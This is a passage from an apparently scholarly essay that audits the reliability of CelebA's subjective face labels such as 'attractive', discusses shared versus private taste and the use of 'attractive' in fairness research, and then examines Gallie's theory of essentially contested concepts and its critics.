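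*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a critical study of automated beauty contests, cites emails with Ziwei Liu, the first author of the CelebA paper. According to these emails, 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the labelling over three months. The study calculates that each of them had to label about 70 pictures an hour, and finds it unsurprising that they made errors. That rate assumes that about twelve people labelled every picture. If each picture went to one person, each labeller had to do fewer than six an hour over three months of eight-hour days. It would be useful to know which is closer to the truth, because twelve opinions about a face are much better evidence than one.

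Researchers still use these labels. Both of the grounded face models described above learned from them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. They used a CelebA-trained program as one of three automated measures of attractiveness, but only as a secondary check because it was not designed specifically to rate attractiveness.

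### Two people label a thousand faces

The most thorough audit of the labels is by Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. They first tested how consistently people can apply the 40 attributes. Two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 cropped CelebA faces, chosen at random.

The annotators disagreed about eyeglasses on only 3 faces, all of people with glasses pushed up onto their heads. They disagreed about hats on 14, mostly because one of them counted scarves or visors. But they disagreed about "attractive" on 377 faces, "pointy nose" on 490 and "high cheekbones" on 512. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

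We can convert the figure for "attractive" into kappa, the chance-corrected measure introduced earlier. The annotators agreed on 623 faces in 1,000, so *P*ₒ = 0.623. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each annotator said yes. If both did so for half the faces, *P*ₑ is 0.5, and

κ = (0.623 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.246

or about 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both said yes to 70% of the faces, chance agreement rises to 0.58 and kappa drops to about 0.10.

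A low kappa doesn't prove that the two had different tastes. They may have had the same taste but used different cutoffs, and yes-or-no labels can't show which. Suppose they would rank the thousand faces in the same order, but one ticks the box for the top 300 and the other for the top 677. They will disagree about 377 faces, all in the middle of the ranking. Similarly, the disagreement about cheekbones on half the faces is what two people tossing coins would produce, but it could also come from two people who see the same differences between faces and use very different cutoffs.

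### The same face twice

Wu and colleagues' second test used the labels that CelebA's users download. Websites copy photographs from one another and change the brightness or the crop, so the collection contains many duplicates. The researchers used face-recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same person, then checked the pairs by eye and discarded any that were not copies of the same photograph, which left 5,068 pairs. Whatever "attractive" means, two copies of the same photograph should get the same label.

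The two labels conflicted in 482 pairs for "attractive", in 860 for "pointy nose" and in 10 for "eyeglasses". To judge these numbers, we need to know how many conflicts random labels would produce. Of the 10,136 pictures in the pairs, 55.7% have the label "attractive" and 44.3% don't. If someone assigned labels at random in these proportions, a pair would conflict whenever one picture got a yes and the other a no, which has a probability of 2 × 0.557 × 0.443 = 0.493. Over 5,068 pairs, that makes about 2,500 conflicts. The inconsistency score is the number of actual conflicts divided by the number expected by chance:

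482 / 2,500 ≈ 0.19

A score of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random labels. (Wu and colleagues describe the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but their published scores can be reproduced only if it is the number expected to differ.) Subtracting the score from 1 puts it on the same scale as kappa and gives 0.81 for "attractive", compared with roughly 0.25 between the two annotators.

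| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators (1,000 faces) | Conflicts between duplicates (5,068 pairs) | Conflicts expected by chance | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 452 | 0.02 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 2,532 | 0.07 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 2,534 | 0.08 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 1,952 | 0.10 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 2,523 | 0.14 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 2,501 | 0.19 |
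| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 2,026 | 0.42 |

"Pointy nose" does badly on both tests. It has the highest inconsistency score of all 40 attributes except "blurry", which describes the picture rather than the face. An inspector who sees "pointy nose" in the prototype table is therefore checking a picture against a term that two people applied no more consistently than chance, and that the company's own staff applied inconsistently to identical noses.

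### Stable labels that other people don't share

Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about "high cheekbones" more than about any other attribute, yet its released labels are fairly stable in the duplicates test, more so than those for "attractive". These results are compatible because the annotators' test compares two people, while the duplicates test compares a labelling process with itself. A process can be consistent even if no one outside it applies the word the same way.

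The company hasn't disclosed its process, so we can only guess why its labels were stable. One worker may have labelled both copies. CelebA groups its photographs by celebrity, and if the company handed out the work the same way, a single worker would have seen all of a star's pictures, perhaps within minutes. That worker's own idea of a high cheekbone would then look like a settled standard. Or the company may have given its staff sample pictures or a written rule that Wu and colleagues' annotators never saw.

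Another possibility is that the workers responded to smiles, which are easier to see. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling". A smile lifts the cheeks, so many workers may have ticked both boxes for a broad grin. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed about smiling on 859 faces but about cheekbones on only 488, so at least one of them was probably not judging cheekbones by the smile.

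Software may also have produced some of the labels. I know of no direct evidence of this for CelebA, but sources disagree about LFWA, a smaller collection that Liu and colleagues released alongside it. They credit the labelling company with both sets of labels, but *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that LFWA's labels came from automatically converting older numerical scores into yes or no. A program would give two copies of a photograph nearly the same score without anyone having judged the cheekbones.

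A model can learn any of these processes. Liu and colleagues' model predicted the "high cheekbones" labels of new faces with 87% accuracy, so it matched the company's labels far better than Wu and colleagues' two annotators matched each other. It reached 81% for "attractive" and 72% for "pointy nose", but a program that always answered "no" would do about as well on "pointy nose", because about 72% of those labels in the duplicates are "no". The cheekbones result meets at least the first condition of model-label match, but the model may have learned one company's labeling habit.

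The duplicates also limit how well any model can predict "attractive". A model that gives both copies of a photograph the same answer must get one label wrong in each of the 482 conflicting pairs, so it can't exceed about 95% on these pictures. Liu and colleagues' 81% is well below this, as is the 79% that Park and He reached with a program that used only the other 39 labels of each face, and no pictures. Better models might close some of the gap. But some of it will remain if the fifty workers had different tastes and mostly labelled different celebrities, because the released data don't show who gave each label.

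### Cleaning "mouth slightly open"

For some attributes, an auditor can also count errors. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt in *MAAD-Face*. Three people checked 50 positive and 50 negative examples of each attribute and judged 85% of CelebA's labels correct, though Terhörst and colleagues cautioned that such figures are only indicators. The 85% is an average across all 40 attributes, and for "attractive", "correct" can only mean that the three checkers agreed with the label.

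Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting errors only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people relabelled at least 500 pictures that CelebA labels as having it and at least 500 that it labels as lacking it, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Of the faces that CelebA labels bald, 43% were not bald, and 57% of those it labels as having a goatee did not have one. More than half of the faces labelled as wearing a necklace had none visible, though Wu and colleagues suspect that the company's staff saw the full photographs, while their own annotators saw crops that ended at the neck.

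The researchers chose to correct all the "mouth slightly open" labels. About 21% of the "false" labels were wrong (the mouth was open), compared with 1.6% of the "true" ones. The paper's abstract mistakenly swaps these two rates. The researchers first wrote a definition that covered awkward cases. For instance, if a straw or a cigarette separates the lips, the mouth counts as open even if the rest of the lips touch. They also added a third value, "information not visible", for people holding a microphone in front of their mouths.

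The cleaning was partly automatic. Wu and colleagues labelled a small set of pictures by hand, trained several classifiers on different portions of it, and had them all label the remaining pictures. Where the classifiers agreed, people audited a sample and accepted the whole group if the sample contained few enough errors. Where they disagreed, people labelled the pictures by hand if there weren't too many, and sent the rest to another round. By the end, people had looked at 60,858 pictures, or 30% of the collection.

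The researchers then trained four kinds of model on the original and the corrected labels:

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Accuracy of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.0–94.2% |
| Original | Corrected | 85.2–86.0% |
| Corrected | Original | 85.3–86.1% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 95.2–95.5% |

The models had learned the original labels, mistakes included. Because the test labels contained the same mistakes, anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that the models had learned to recognise an open mouth. The fault is visible only in the second row, which uses better labels supplied from outside.

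Averaged over the test pictures, the heat map of one model trained on corrected labels was centred on the mouth, while that of the same kind of model trained on the original labels had no clear focus there. Wu and colleagues add in their supplementary material that both models' heat maps highlighted a sensible area when the models answered "true", but that the original model's highlighted the area around the eyes when it answered "false", the value with most of the errors. Heat maps can mislead, as Margeloiu and colleagues warned, but the fall in accuracy supports the same conclusion.

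Even this correction involved some choice. The cleaned collection has about 30,000 more mouths labelled open than the original, but the error rates from the audit would predict only about 20,000 more. The new definition may account for some of the difference, since it counts borderline cases as open. Nobody is likely to object, because little depends on whether the mouth of a person with a straw is labelled open or closed.

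If the same procedure were applied to "attractive", a new annotator would reject many of the corrected labels, and nobody could show that the annotator was mistaken. Wu and colleagues wanted labels that a new, independent annotator would match at least 95% of the time, but their own two annotators agreed on 62% of the faces for "attractive". Two people could still discuss the 377 disputed faces until they agreed, train classifiers on the result, and use them to relabel the rest. Accuracy might well rise, because two people's joint taste is probably easier to learn than the separate tastes of fifty. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, and they suggest that some face attributes may be too subjective to be useful.

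### Shared and private taste

Psychologists have measured how much of the disagreement about facial attractiveness reflects personal taste. The standard method comes from Johannes Hönekopp, who had people rate the same faces twice to separate lasting preferences from inconsistency.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 young women, who rated 100 male faces on a scale from 1 to 7 in two sessions a week apart. About half of them rated the faces by their own taste. For this group, the researchers split the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, into parts. Differences between faces that the women agreed on contributed 1.179, which is shared taste. Differences in which faces each woman preferred contributed 0.677, which is private taste. The private share of taste is therefore

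0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) ≈ 0.36

Some women also generally gave higher ratings than others. If we count this as part of their taste, rather than as how they use the scale, the private share rises to 0.44. For abstract paintings, the private share was 0.74 or 0.79.

Other studies put the split between private and shared taste in faces closer to half and half. Hönekopp found that the two contributed about equally, and Medical News Today reported a similar estimate from Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues, whose online test drew over 35,000 participants. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) asked groups of about 30 people to rate 84 faces or 84 voices twice, with each group judging one quality. For voices, people mostly shared their impressions of age, gender and health, while their impressions of attractiveness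 and trustworthiness were about as much private as shared. Impressions of faces followed much the same pattern when the faces and voices were closely matched.

No single percentage is right for all faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes, summarising Hönekopp's work, that the shared part of taste varies considerably with how varied the faces are. Leder and colleagues chose faces that an earlier group had found attractive and unattractive. CelebA consists of celebrities, many of whom owe their careers partly to their looks, so private taste may well count for more there.

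Averaging ratings hides differences in individual taste almost completely. In Leder and colleagues' study, any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.5, yet the reliability of the average rating was above 0.98. With nearly fifty raters, individual preferences cancel out, so another fifty similar women would produce almost the same averages. A dataset's builders could therefore truthfully report very high reliability for a label on which any two annotators often disagree.

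The source of private taste is less clear. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) studied two samples of Australian twins, of 1,547 and 1,231 people. They found that genes had only a small effect on which images a person preferred, but a substantial effect on how typical the person's taste was. Some people therefore represent the crowd's taste better than others, and a company that hires a handful of annotators can't know how typical their tastes are.

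### "Attractive" as a report about a population

These results suggest that the label might still be usable if "attractive" were defined relative to a stated population. A face would be attractive for population P if more than a certain share of P would call it attractive under specified viewing conditions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, because whether they apply depends on how people respond.

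This definition would let researchers validate a dataset's labels. If a face is labeled as attractive to most Viennese women in their twenties, a researcher can show it to a fresh sample of these women and count how many agree. If the label is wrong, more data will correct it. Researchers would measure disagreement between individuals instead of treating it as a flaw in the labels.

It also shows that one person's opinion is weak evidence of what the population thinks. If 60% of the population would say yes to a face, a randomly chosen annotator will say no 40% of the time. A sample of 60 people will usually give an estimate between 48% and 72%, and a sample of 2,500 will usually come within two percentage points of 60%.

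Some collections already come close to this standard. *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018) had 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 score each face from 1 to 5. It showed them about 10% of the faces twice and asked for another rating when a volunteer's two sets of scores didn't match well enough. The Face Research Lab London Set has only 102 faces, but 2,513 people rated them, and the set records each rater's age, sex and sexual orientation. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compares AI models with these ratings and concludes that the models systematically overrate attractiveness. That conclusion is meaningful because the models are compared with a stated group of people.

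CelebA can't support a comparison of this kind. The relevant population would presumably be young adults in mainland China around 2015, but the fifty workers were not a random sample of them, and the dataset records only one yes or no per picture, without vote counts. Showing the faces to a new sample today would produce a label with a clear meaning, but any mismatch with the old label could be due to a change in taste, the old workers' peculiarities, or instructions that nobody can consult.

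The labelling procedure should be stated along with the population, because it matters too. Two of Alvero and colleagues' automated measures were trained on judgements by young people in China, one using the SCUT ratings and the other CelebA's labels. On faces made by image generators, the SCUT measure scored men slightly higher, while the CelebA measure scored women higher by nearly half a standard deviation. A likely reason is that the SCUT volunteers rated men and women in separate batches, so they compared women with women and men with men, while CelebA's workers apparently used a single box for everyone. The two measures were also trained on different pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

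The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate how attractive each face was to people in general. The two groups ranked the faces in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98, but the women who rated for people in general gave an average of 3.79, while those who rated for themselves gave 2.97. The averages should have been closer if "attractive" already meant "attractive to people in general" and the women judged this accurately. The women who rated for others expected people in general to give higher ratings than women like themselves actually gave.

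The women may have been right, since "people in general" includes men and older people, whom the study didn't ask. Still, the gap matters a great deal for a yes-or-no label, because an annotator who asks herself "would people find him attractive?" will tick the box for many faces that she would leave blank if she asked "do I find him attractive?" The private share of taste also fell only from 0.36 to 0.27, so the women still differed about what others like. A builder who wants to know how a population responds should therefore ask people for their own responses and count them, instead of asking a few people to guess the total.

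The labels also depend on which population is chosen for polling. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* reports that average ratings of faces varied more between cultures than between two samples from one culture. *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* reconstructed which face shapes and complexions 80 individuals found attractive, and found differences both between cultures and between people within each culture. *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* cites differences by the rater's age and sex. Polling can establish what each group likes, but it can't settle which group's preferences a face-labelling program in Lagos or Seoul ought to follow.

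The main objection to the population view is that whether a face is attractive is a different question from how many people find it attractive. A woman who believes that everyone around her has been misled by fashion can say that a face is attractive even though hardly anyone agrees. She may be wrong, but she would be contradicting herself only if the word meant "popular". A poll about photographs also wouldn't persuade the annotator from earlier who thinks that attractiveness lies in how a person moves and talks. I think this objection succeeds against the view as an account of what everyone means by the word. It isn't a reason to avoid using the view to define a dataset's label, provided that the label's name makes that definition clear.

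A label of this kind could be accurate and still be a bad basis for a decision. If a population's taste follows a racial hierarchy, an accurate report of that taste will too. Alvero and colleagues' three automated measures differed on which groups' generated faces ranked highest, but all three ranked the faces made from the prompts "Nigerian", "Black" and "Ethiopian" lowest.

### A stand-in for a hiring decision

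Even so, "attractive" became a popular target for fairness research. Computer scientists testing a method for reducing discrimination need a decision that favours some people over others, and public collections of photographs rarely contain one. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Fairness GAN* that the attribute "certainly has shortcomings", but they chose it because it was the only one in CelebA that recorded a judgement of quality rather than a feature such as baldness. They then treated it "just like a hiring decision".

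Their method generates artificial faces with less biased labels, then trains a classifier on them. One goal was equality of opportunity, meaning that among people who deserve a favourable decision, each group should be equally likely to get one. Here, the "deserving" are the faces that CelebA labels attractive. Before the correction, a classifier missed 12% of the women with this label and 42% of the men. Afterwards, it missed 21% of the women and 44% of the men. The gap narrowed only because the classifier got worse for both groups, but more so for women, and its overall error rate rose from 20% to 27%.

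This use of the label is reasonable as long as the researchers conclude only that their method can equalise error rates, and not that it has made judgements of faces fairer. The method works on columns of ones and zeros, so testing it requires only a column in which the groups differ.

Critics have mostly objected to the second conclusion. Park and He argue that "attractive" can't serve as an independent standard of fairness, because the label is itself a social judgement that needs auditing. In CelebA, women receive it more often than men overall, but not in every group of faces. Park and He sorted the faces by which cluster of attributes they matched best. One cluster includes youth, makeup and smiling, and another includes grey hair, a double chin, facial hair and neckties. Among women, 75% of the faces in the youthful cluster had the label "attractive", compared with 6% in the second.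 Among men, the figures were 28% and 10%. Park and He acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because few women fell into the second cluster and the faces within a cluster still differ. The result is consistent with an old complaint about film and television, that women must look young to count as good-looking but men need not.

Equality of opportunity can't detect this double standard, because it uses the labels to determine who deserves what. A classifier that reproduced every CelebA label would accept everyone the workers had found attractive, man or woman, and so would pass the test. But it would still accept three-quarters of the women in the youthful cluster and about one in seventeen of the women in the other cluster.

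## Gallie's champions: sharing an example while disputing the concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described disputes in which the parties accept the same example but disagree about what it takes to follow it. The people who labelled CelebA and the critics who find a double standard in the labels would probably agree that certain faces are attractive. If their dispute is of this kind, that agreement would not be a good start towards agreeing about the rest.

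Suppose a visitor to a gallery says that a picture is in oils, and her friend says it is in tempera. They mean the same thing by "in oils", and a restorer could tell them who is right. If the visitor says that the picture is a work of art and her friend denies it, they may agree about everything on the canvas and disagree about what deserves to be called a work of art. Gallie wanted to show that some lasting disputes of this second kind are sustained by "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument can end them. He thought that people usually explain such disputes away as muddles about words or as clashes of taste presented as argument, and that some are neither.

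### A championship without points or judges

Gallie made his case with an invented sport, similar to skittles, in which every player bowls at certain objects. Each team puts a different quality first, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, though every team needs some of each. The champions are the team that plays the game best, but the games never stop for a final, nobody counts points, and there are no judges.

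Each team has loyal supporters and also some floating ones, attracted by its play and by the noise its loyal supporters make. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody can admit that it is the "effective" champion. The other supporters still call their own team the champions, perhaps the "true" champions or "morally" the champions. They believe their team plays best, and they try to persuade others of this. The teams therefore compete both for the title and over the standard for awarding it.

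Counting supporters would identify the effective champions but would not help settle this dispute, just as a poll about faces wouldn't persuade the woman who thinks fashion has misled everyone.

### Seven conditions

Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. In plain words, they are:

1. The concept gives credit for an achievement that people value.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
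3. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity. Nothing in the game itself makes it a mistake to put speed before direction, or direction before speed.
4. The achievement is open to change that nobody can predict. On a slow alley or in bad light, the fast bowlers may have to adapt their game, and they may earn more admiration for it.
5. Each party knows that others use the concept differently, has some appreciation of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.
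6. All the parties derive their use from an original exemplar, a model case whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow.

His real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he admits that none of them fits perfectly. Democracy shows how the conditions work together. One person thinks it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, another thinks it is mainly every citizen's equal chance to reach political office, and a third thinks it is mainly active participation in politics at every level. All three can claim descent from a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. The tradition is vague, but it can still serve as an exemplar. Gallie points out that many different movements say the French Revolution inspired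 them.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is that competition be good for the achievement. Gallie concedes that his sport is an unusually favourable case, and that a championship might instead ruin the players or split their society into savage factions. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, thinks the condition holds only in very exceptional circumstances. Rival Christians have burnt and tortured one another, and even milder opponents would be half pretending if they believed they needed each other's opposition.

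### Why the parties need an exemplar

Gallie raises a serious objection to his own example, that the supporters may be arguing about different things. One team is trying to bowl as fast as possible and another as straight as possible, so two titles, "best fast bowlers" and "best straight bowlers", would end the quarrel. He first replies that nobody would call a team the champions without believing that it was playing the same game as its rivals, only better. But a critic can answer that this belief may be mistaken.

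Gallie grants that this is a fair challenge and answers it by giving the teams a history. Each team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an earlier team, which he calls a "prototype team", or of a succession of teams. Everyone accepts that the earlier team played the game as it should be played. It was both fast and accurate, and its admirers came to value these qualities in different proportions. The fast bowlers and the straight bowlers each sincerely think that they are carrying on its way of playing. They are contesting the same title because both are trying to follow its example.

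On Gallie's account, the two teams have a reason to argue only because they agree about the example. Otherwise they would be pursuing different projects. But neither team can win by pointing to the example, since the other admires it just as much. Gallie concludes that it seems impossible to find a general principle for deciding which of two such teams has done best.

In the face classifier that Colamonaco and colleagues designed, the encoder determines how closely a new nose resembles the stored prototype. Gallie's championship has no equivalent for comparing a new team with the prototype team, because the supporters disagree about which resemblances matter. Two inspectors who approve the same face for different reasons are in the same position as these supporters.

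### The same exemplar with different weights

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Gallie, whose championship has no scores. Suppose that everyone rates the exemplar at 8 for speed and 8 for direction. Two new teams then appear, a fast one that scores 9 and 4, and a straight one that scores 4 and 9. A supporter measures how far a team is from the exemplar by taking the gap on each quality, multiplying it by the importance she gives that quality, and adding the results:

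distance = *w* × |speed − 8| + (1 − *w*) × |direction − 8|

Here *w* is the weight she gives to speed, between 0 and 1. For a supporter with a weight of 0.8, the fast team's distance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and the straight team's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. For a supporter with a weight of 0.2, the two distances are swapped.

| Team | Speed | Direction | Distance if speed counts 0.8 | Distance if direction counts 0.8 |
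|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast team | 9 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Straight team | 4 | 9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

If both supporters accept a team as a true follower when its distance is 2 or less, each accepts one team and rejects the other. They agree about the exemplar, every score and the cut-off.

The exemplar's distance from itself is 0 whatever the weights, so studying it cannot show the supporters how they differ. For that, they need a lopsided case, such as the fast team.

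A compromise with equal weights doesn't help much either, because it puts both teams at a distance of 2.5 and rejects them both. The fast team's distance is 4 − 3*w*, where *w* is the weight on speed, so it is 2 or less only if *w* is at least two-thirds. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 can hide the dispute, since both supporters then accept both teams, but they still rank them in opposite orders.

(This measure treats extra speed as a departure from the exemplar, which a keen supporter might dispute. If only shortfalls counted, the two supporters would reach the same verdicts, but equal weights would put both teams exactly on the cut-off.)

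Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, works through a similar model with four features instead of two. One person gives the first feature 5 points and the others 3 each, while another gives the second feature 7 points and the others 2 each. An object that lacks only the second feature gets 11 points from the first person and 6 from the second. An object that lacks only the first feature gets 9 points from the first person and 11 from the second. The two people disagree about which object is the better case, but they would agree about an object that fully had all four features. In this model, people dispute whether the concept applies only when a feature is missing or present to a lesser degree.

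Pennanen considers such models too simple to capture everything Gallie meant. They take the list of features as given, but real parties may also disagree about what belongs on it. A supporter who thinks the old team was great because of its spin would reject the table above, whatever weights it used.

### Inheriting a tradition

Many of Gallie's readers ignored or rejected the exemplar. Evnine thinks it is central to the theory, and explains it by comparison with an account of words such as "water" and "tiger" that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to this account, people fixed the meaning of "water" by attaching the word to samples from rivers and lakes, not by writing a definition. The word then applied to whatever was of the same kind as those samples. Since the samples were H₂O, the word meant H₂O even when nobody knew any chemistry. A liquid on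 another planet that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water.

On Evnine's reading, a word such as "Christianity" also depends on a sample and a relation to it. The sample is an early stage of a tradition, including the Bible, the life of Jesus, the apostles and the first churches. The relation is inheritance: something counts as real Christianity today if it is the rightful heir of that early stage. In the United States, one group of Christians stresses self-reliance and punishment, another stresses forgiveness and peace, and each can find support in the Bible. They can't settle the dispute by taking two new names, because both claim the same inheritance, which Evnine calls "the family silver".

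If two people disagree about whether a clear liquid is water, its chemical composition will settle the question, but a dispute over a tradition has no comparable hidden fact to settle it. Evnine imagines two children who both claim their parents' cow. The younger says that their parents loved her best, and the elder points out that the neighbours leave everything to the firstborn. A court could award the cow to one of them. Religions and artistic movements usually have no court that all the parties accept, and without one, Evnine argues, there is no fact about who the rightful heir is.

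History still matters to these disputes. If one group bases its claim on some feature of the early churches, a historian may be able to show that people at the time thought it minor. This would weaken the claim, though it wouldn't establish that the rival group is the heir. Evidence about a tradition therefore matters more than it would in a clash of tastes, but it can't settle the dispute the way a chemical test can settle whether something is water.

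Even the case of water involves a choice about which similarity matters. The first samples were H₂O, but they were also clear, thirst-quenching liquids. Ice shares only their composition, and the liquid on the other planet shares only their look and use. If people had never made that choice, they might have argued about whether ice was water. Evnine answers that they could then have introduced two words and lost nothing. Heirs can't do this, because only one of them can keep the inheritance. His comparison suggests testing other disputes by asking whether the parties would be content with two words.

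The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that a concept's present use doesn't depend on its origins. If Gallie were right, he argued, whether a concept is essentially contested would be a "hostage of the past". He asked whether relations between the churches would have been different if historians had shown that Christ never existed. Evnine replies that the exemplar is a whole stage of a tradition rather than one man, and that stories about Jesus could have played the same part in it. But he accepts that the theory depends on history, since there has to be an actual inheritance for people to dispute.

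This condition leads Evnine to conclude that most writers who have called freedom, power or social justice essentially contested were wrong, because these are general ideas and not particular traditions. These ideas may be contested in some other way. Loosening the condition avoids this result. Pennanen discusses Mark Criley's suggestion that the parties needn't all agree on any single example, as long as their examples overlap enough to show that they are arguing about the same concept. That is easier to satisfy but much vaguer, since it leaves open how much overlap is enough.

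### "Painful" and other words that do not praise

In a footnote, Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his three structural conditions: the thing described has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and the thing is open to unpredictable change. In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, Väyrynen argues that the word "painful" meets all three.

How painful a day was depends on at least the intensity and duration of the pain. Suppose one patient has a mild ache all day and another has a few short bursts of severe pain. Which of them had the more painful day depends on how much weight one gives to intensity relative to duration, and new circumstances may give people reasons to change the weights. An exemplar is also easy to find, since everyone would accept a day of severe, unbroken pain as painful. People can then disagree about which patient's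 day is closer to it, just as the supporters disagree about the two teams.

According to Väyrynen, "painful" is not a word of praise or blame. Pain may well be bad, but someone who denied this would be mistaken about pain, not about English. Väyrynen also uses the example of "money", which economists define by three functions, as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value. Something can perform one of these well and another badly. Biologists likewise use several criteria to decide what counts as a species. Coyotes and wolves can interbreed, but we count them as different species.

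These examples are convincing, and they show that the structure Gallie described comes from a word having several dimensions. Gallie could still stipulate that only words of praise are essentially contested, but that wouldn't help explain why people dispute them.

Väyrynen also denies that such disputes must be endless. In a cooking contest where only the hottest dishes impress, one cook may call a curry spicy and another reply that it isn't. They are probably settling on a standard of spiciness rather than trying to discover an existing one, and the second cook wants one that requires more chilli. Similarly, if a hospital is short of painkillers, its doctors may have to decide whether a chronic ailment is more painful than one with brief, intense attacks. They could agree to give duration extra weight because chronic pain does more damage to a patient's life, and that decision about how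 to use the word "painful" would affect who gets the drugs.

In the arithmetic above, the supporters would be negotiating over *w*. An agreement can end their argument even if it is a bad agreement. Two people at a conference on international development might agree that anyone with a thousand dollars to spare counts as rich, but Väyrynen notes that outsiders could object on many grounds. Outsiders could also object when the people who write instructions for annotators agree on the weights among themselves.

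Väyrynen points out that two people who disagree about whether something is just may be disagreeing about how to use the word on this occasion, what it should mean in general, what justice is, or which features make an arrangement just. Agreeing on weights for the occasion could leave the other three questions open. Because disputes can differ in these ways, Väyrynen doubts that "essentially contested" picks out a single phenomenon.

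### The charge of relativism

Barry Clarke charged in 1979 that if no general principle can decide between the teams, every supporter's view is as good as any other. Pennanen quotes his conclusion that any idiosyncratic use of such a concept would be "as valid as any alternative idiosyncratic usage". John Gray made the related argument that if the parties' outlooks are too different to compare, they share no concept and have nothing to contest.

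Gallie requires a common exemplar, so he avoids Gray's argument, which would succeed against someone who thought that the outlooks had nothing in common. The exemplar also limits what the parties can say. Consider a team that scores 2 for speed and 2 for direction. Its distance from the exemplar is 6 whatever the weights, so both supporters reject it. If the fast team improves its direction from 4 to 6, everyone who gives direction any weight must agree that it has moved closer to the exemplar. As Christine Swanton and others have argued, people can judge some uses better than others even if they can't agree on the best. Pennanen similarly answers Clarke that room for variation doesn't make every use acceptable, because the world limits how people can sensibly apply a concept.

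Gallie's main reply concerns people who change their minds. He imagines a wavering supporter of a team whose style lies between those of two others. The fast bowlers give a performance that makes him see much more clearly what speed contributed to the old team's play, and he switches to their side. The same performance slightly shakes his former companions, and even the supporters of more distant styles take notice. Its effect on each person depends on what they already valued, but they can all recognise its force.

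For example, if the performance raises the waverer's weight for speed from 0.65 to 0.70, the fast team's distance falls from 2.05 to 1.90, and he now accepts the team. For a keen supporter of direction whose weight for speed rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the distance falls from 3.40 to 3.25. She has responded to the same evidence by the same amount, but she still rejects the team.

This shows that a person can have reasons for changing sides but, as Criley has pointed out, not that the two sides are arguing about the same thing. Gallie still needs the exemplar to show that. Gallie also admits that reasons can't fully explain which side a person takes. Psychology or the history of the groups people belong to may explain why speed appeals to one person and direction to another. The relativist is right to this extent, but this is a much weaker claim than Clarke's.

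Gray added that the theory might undermine itself, because if the concept of an essentially contested concept were itself essentially contested, nobody could ever establish that a concept was of this kind. Pennanen answers that Gallie need not accept that it is essentially contested. Gallie's first condition is that the concept must name a valued achievement, as justice does, and being an essentially contested concept is not a valued achievement.

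A separate, practical worry is that people who learn they can never win an argument might stop arguing and suppress their opponents instead. Gallie took this seriously, but he thought that anyone willing to reason only when certain of victory was never very reasonable. He hoped that most people would come to see their rivals as a permanent source of useful criticism and would argue better as a result. He offered no evidence for this, and the history of religious wars gives reason to doubt it.

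### Testing "attractive", "professional" and "harmful"

Gallie did not discuss any of these three words, and some of the verdicts below are open to argument.

| Condition | Attractive (a face) | Professional (conduct or dress) | Harmful (a chatbot's reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a valued achievement | It praises, but a face is hardly an achievement | Yes | No, it condemns |
| Has several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
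| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open to unpredictable change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parties defend their use against others | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Parties accept one exemplar | No | Sometimes | They accept clear cases, but there is nothing to carry on |
| Competition develops the achievement | No | Doubtful | No |

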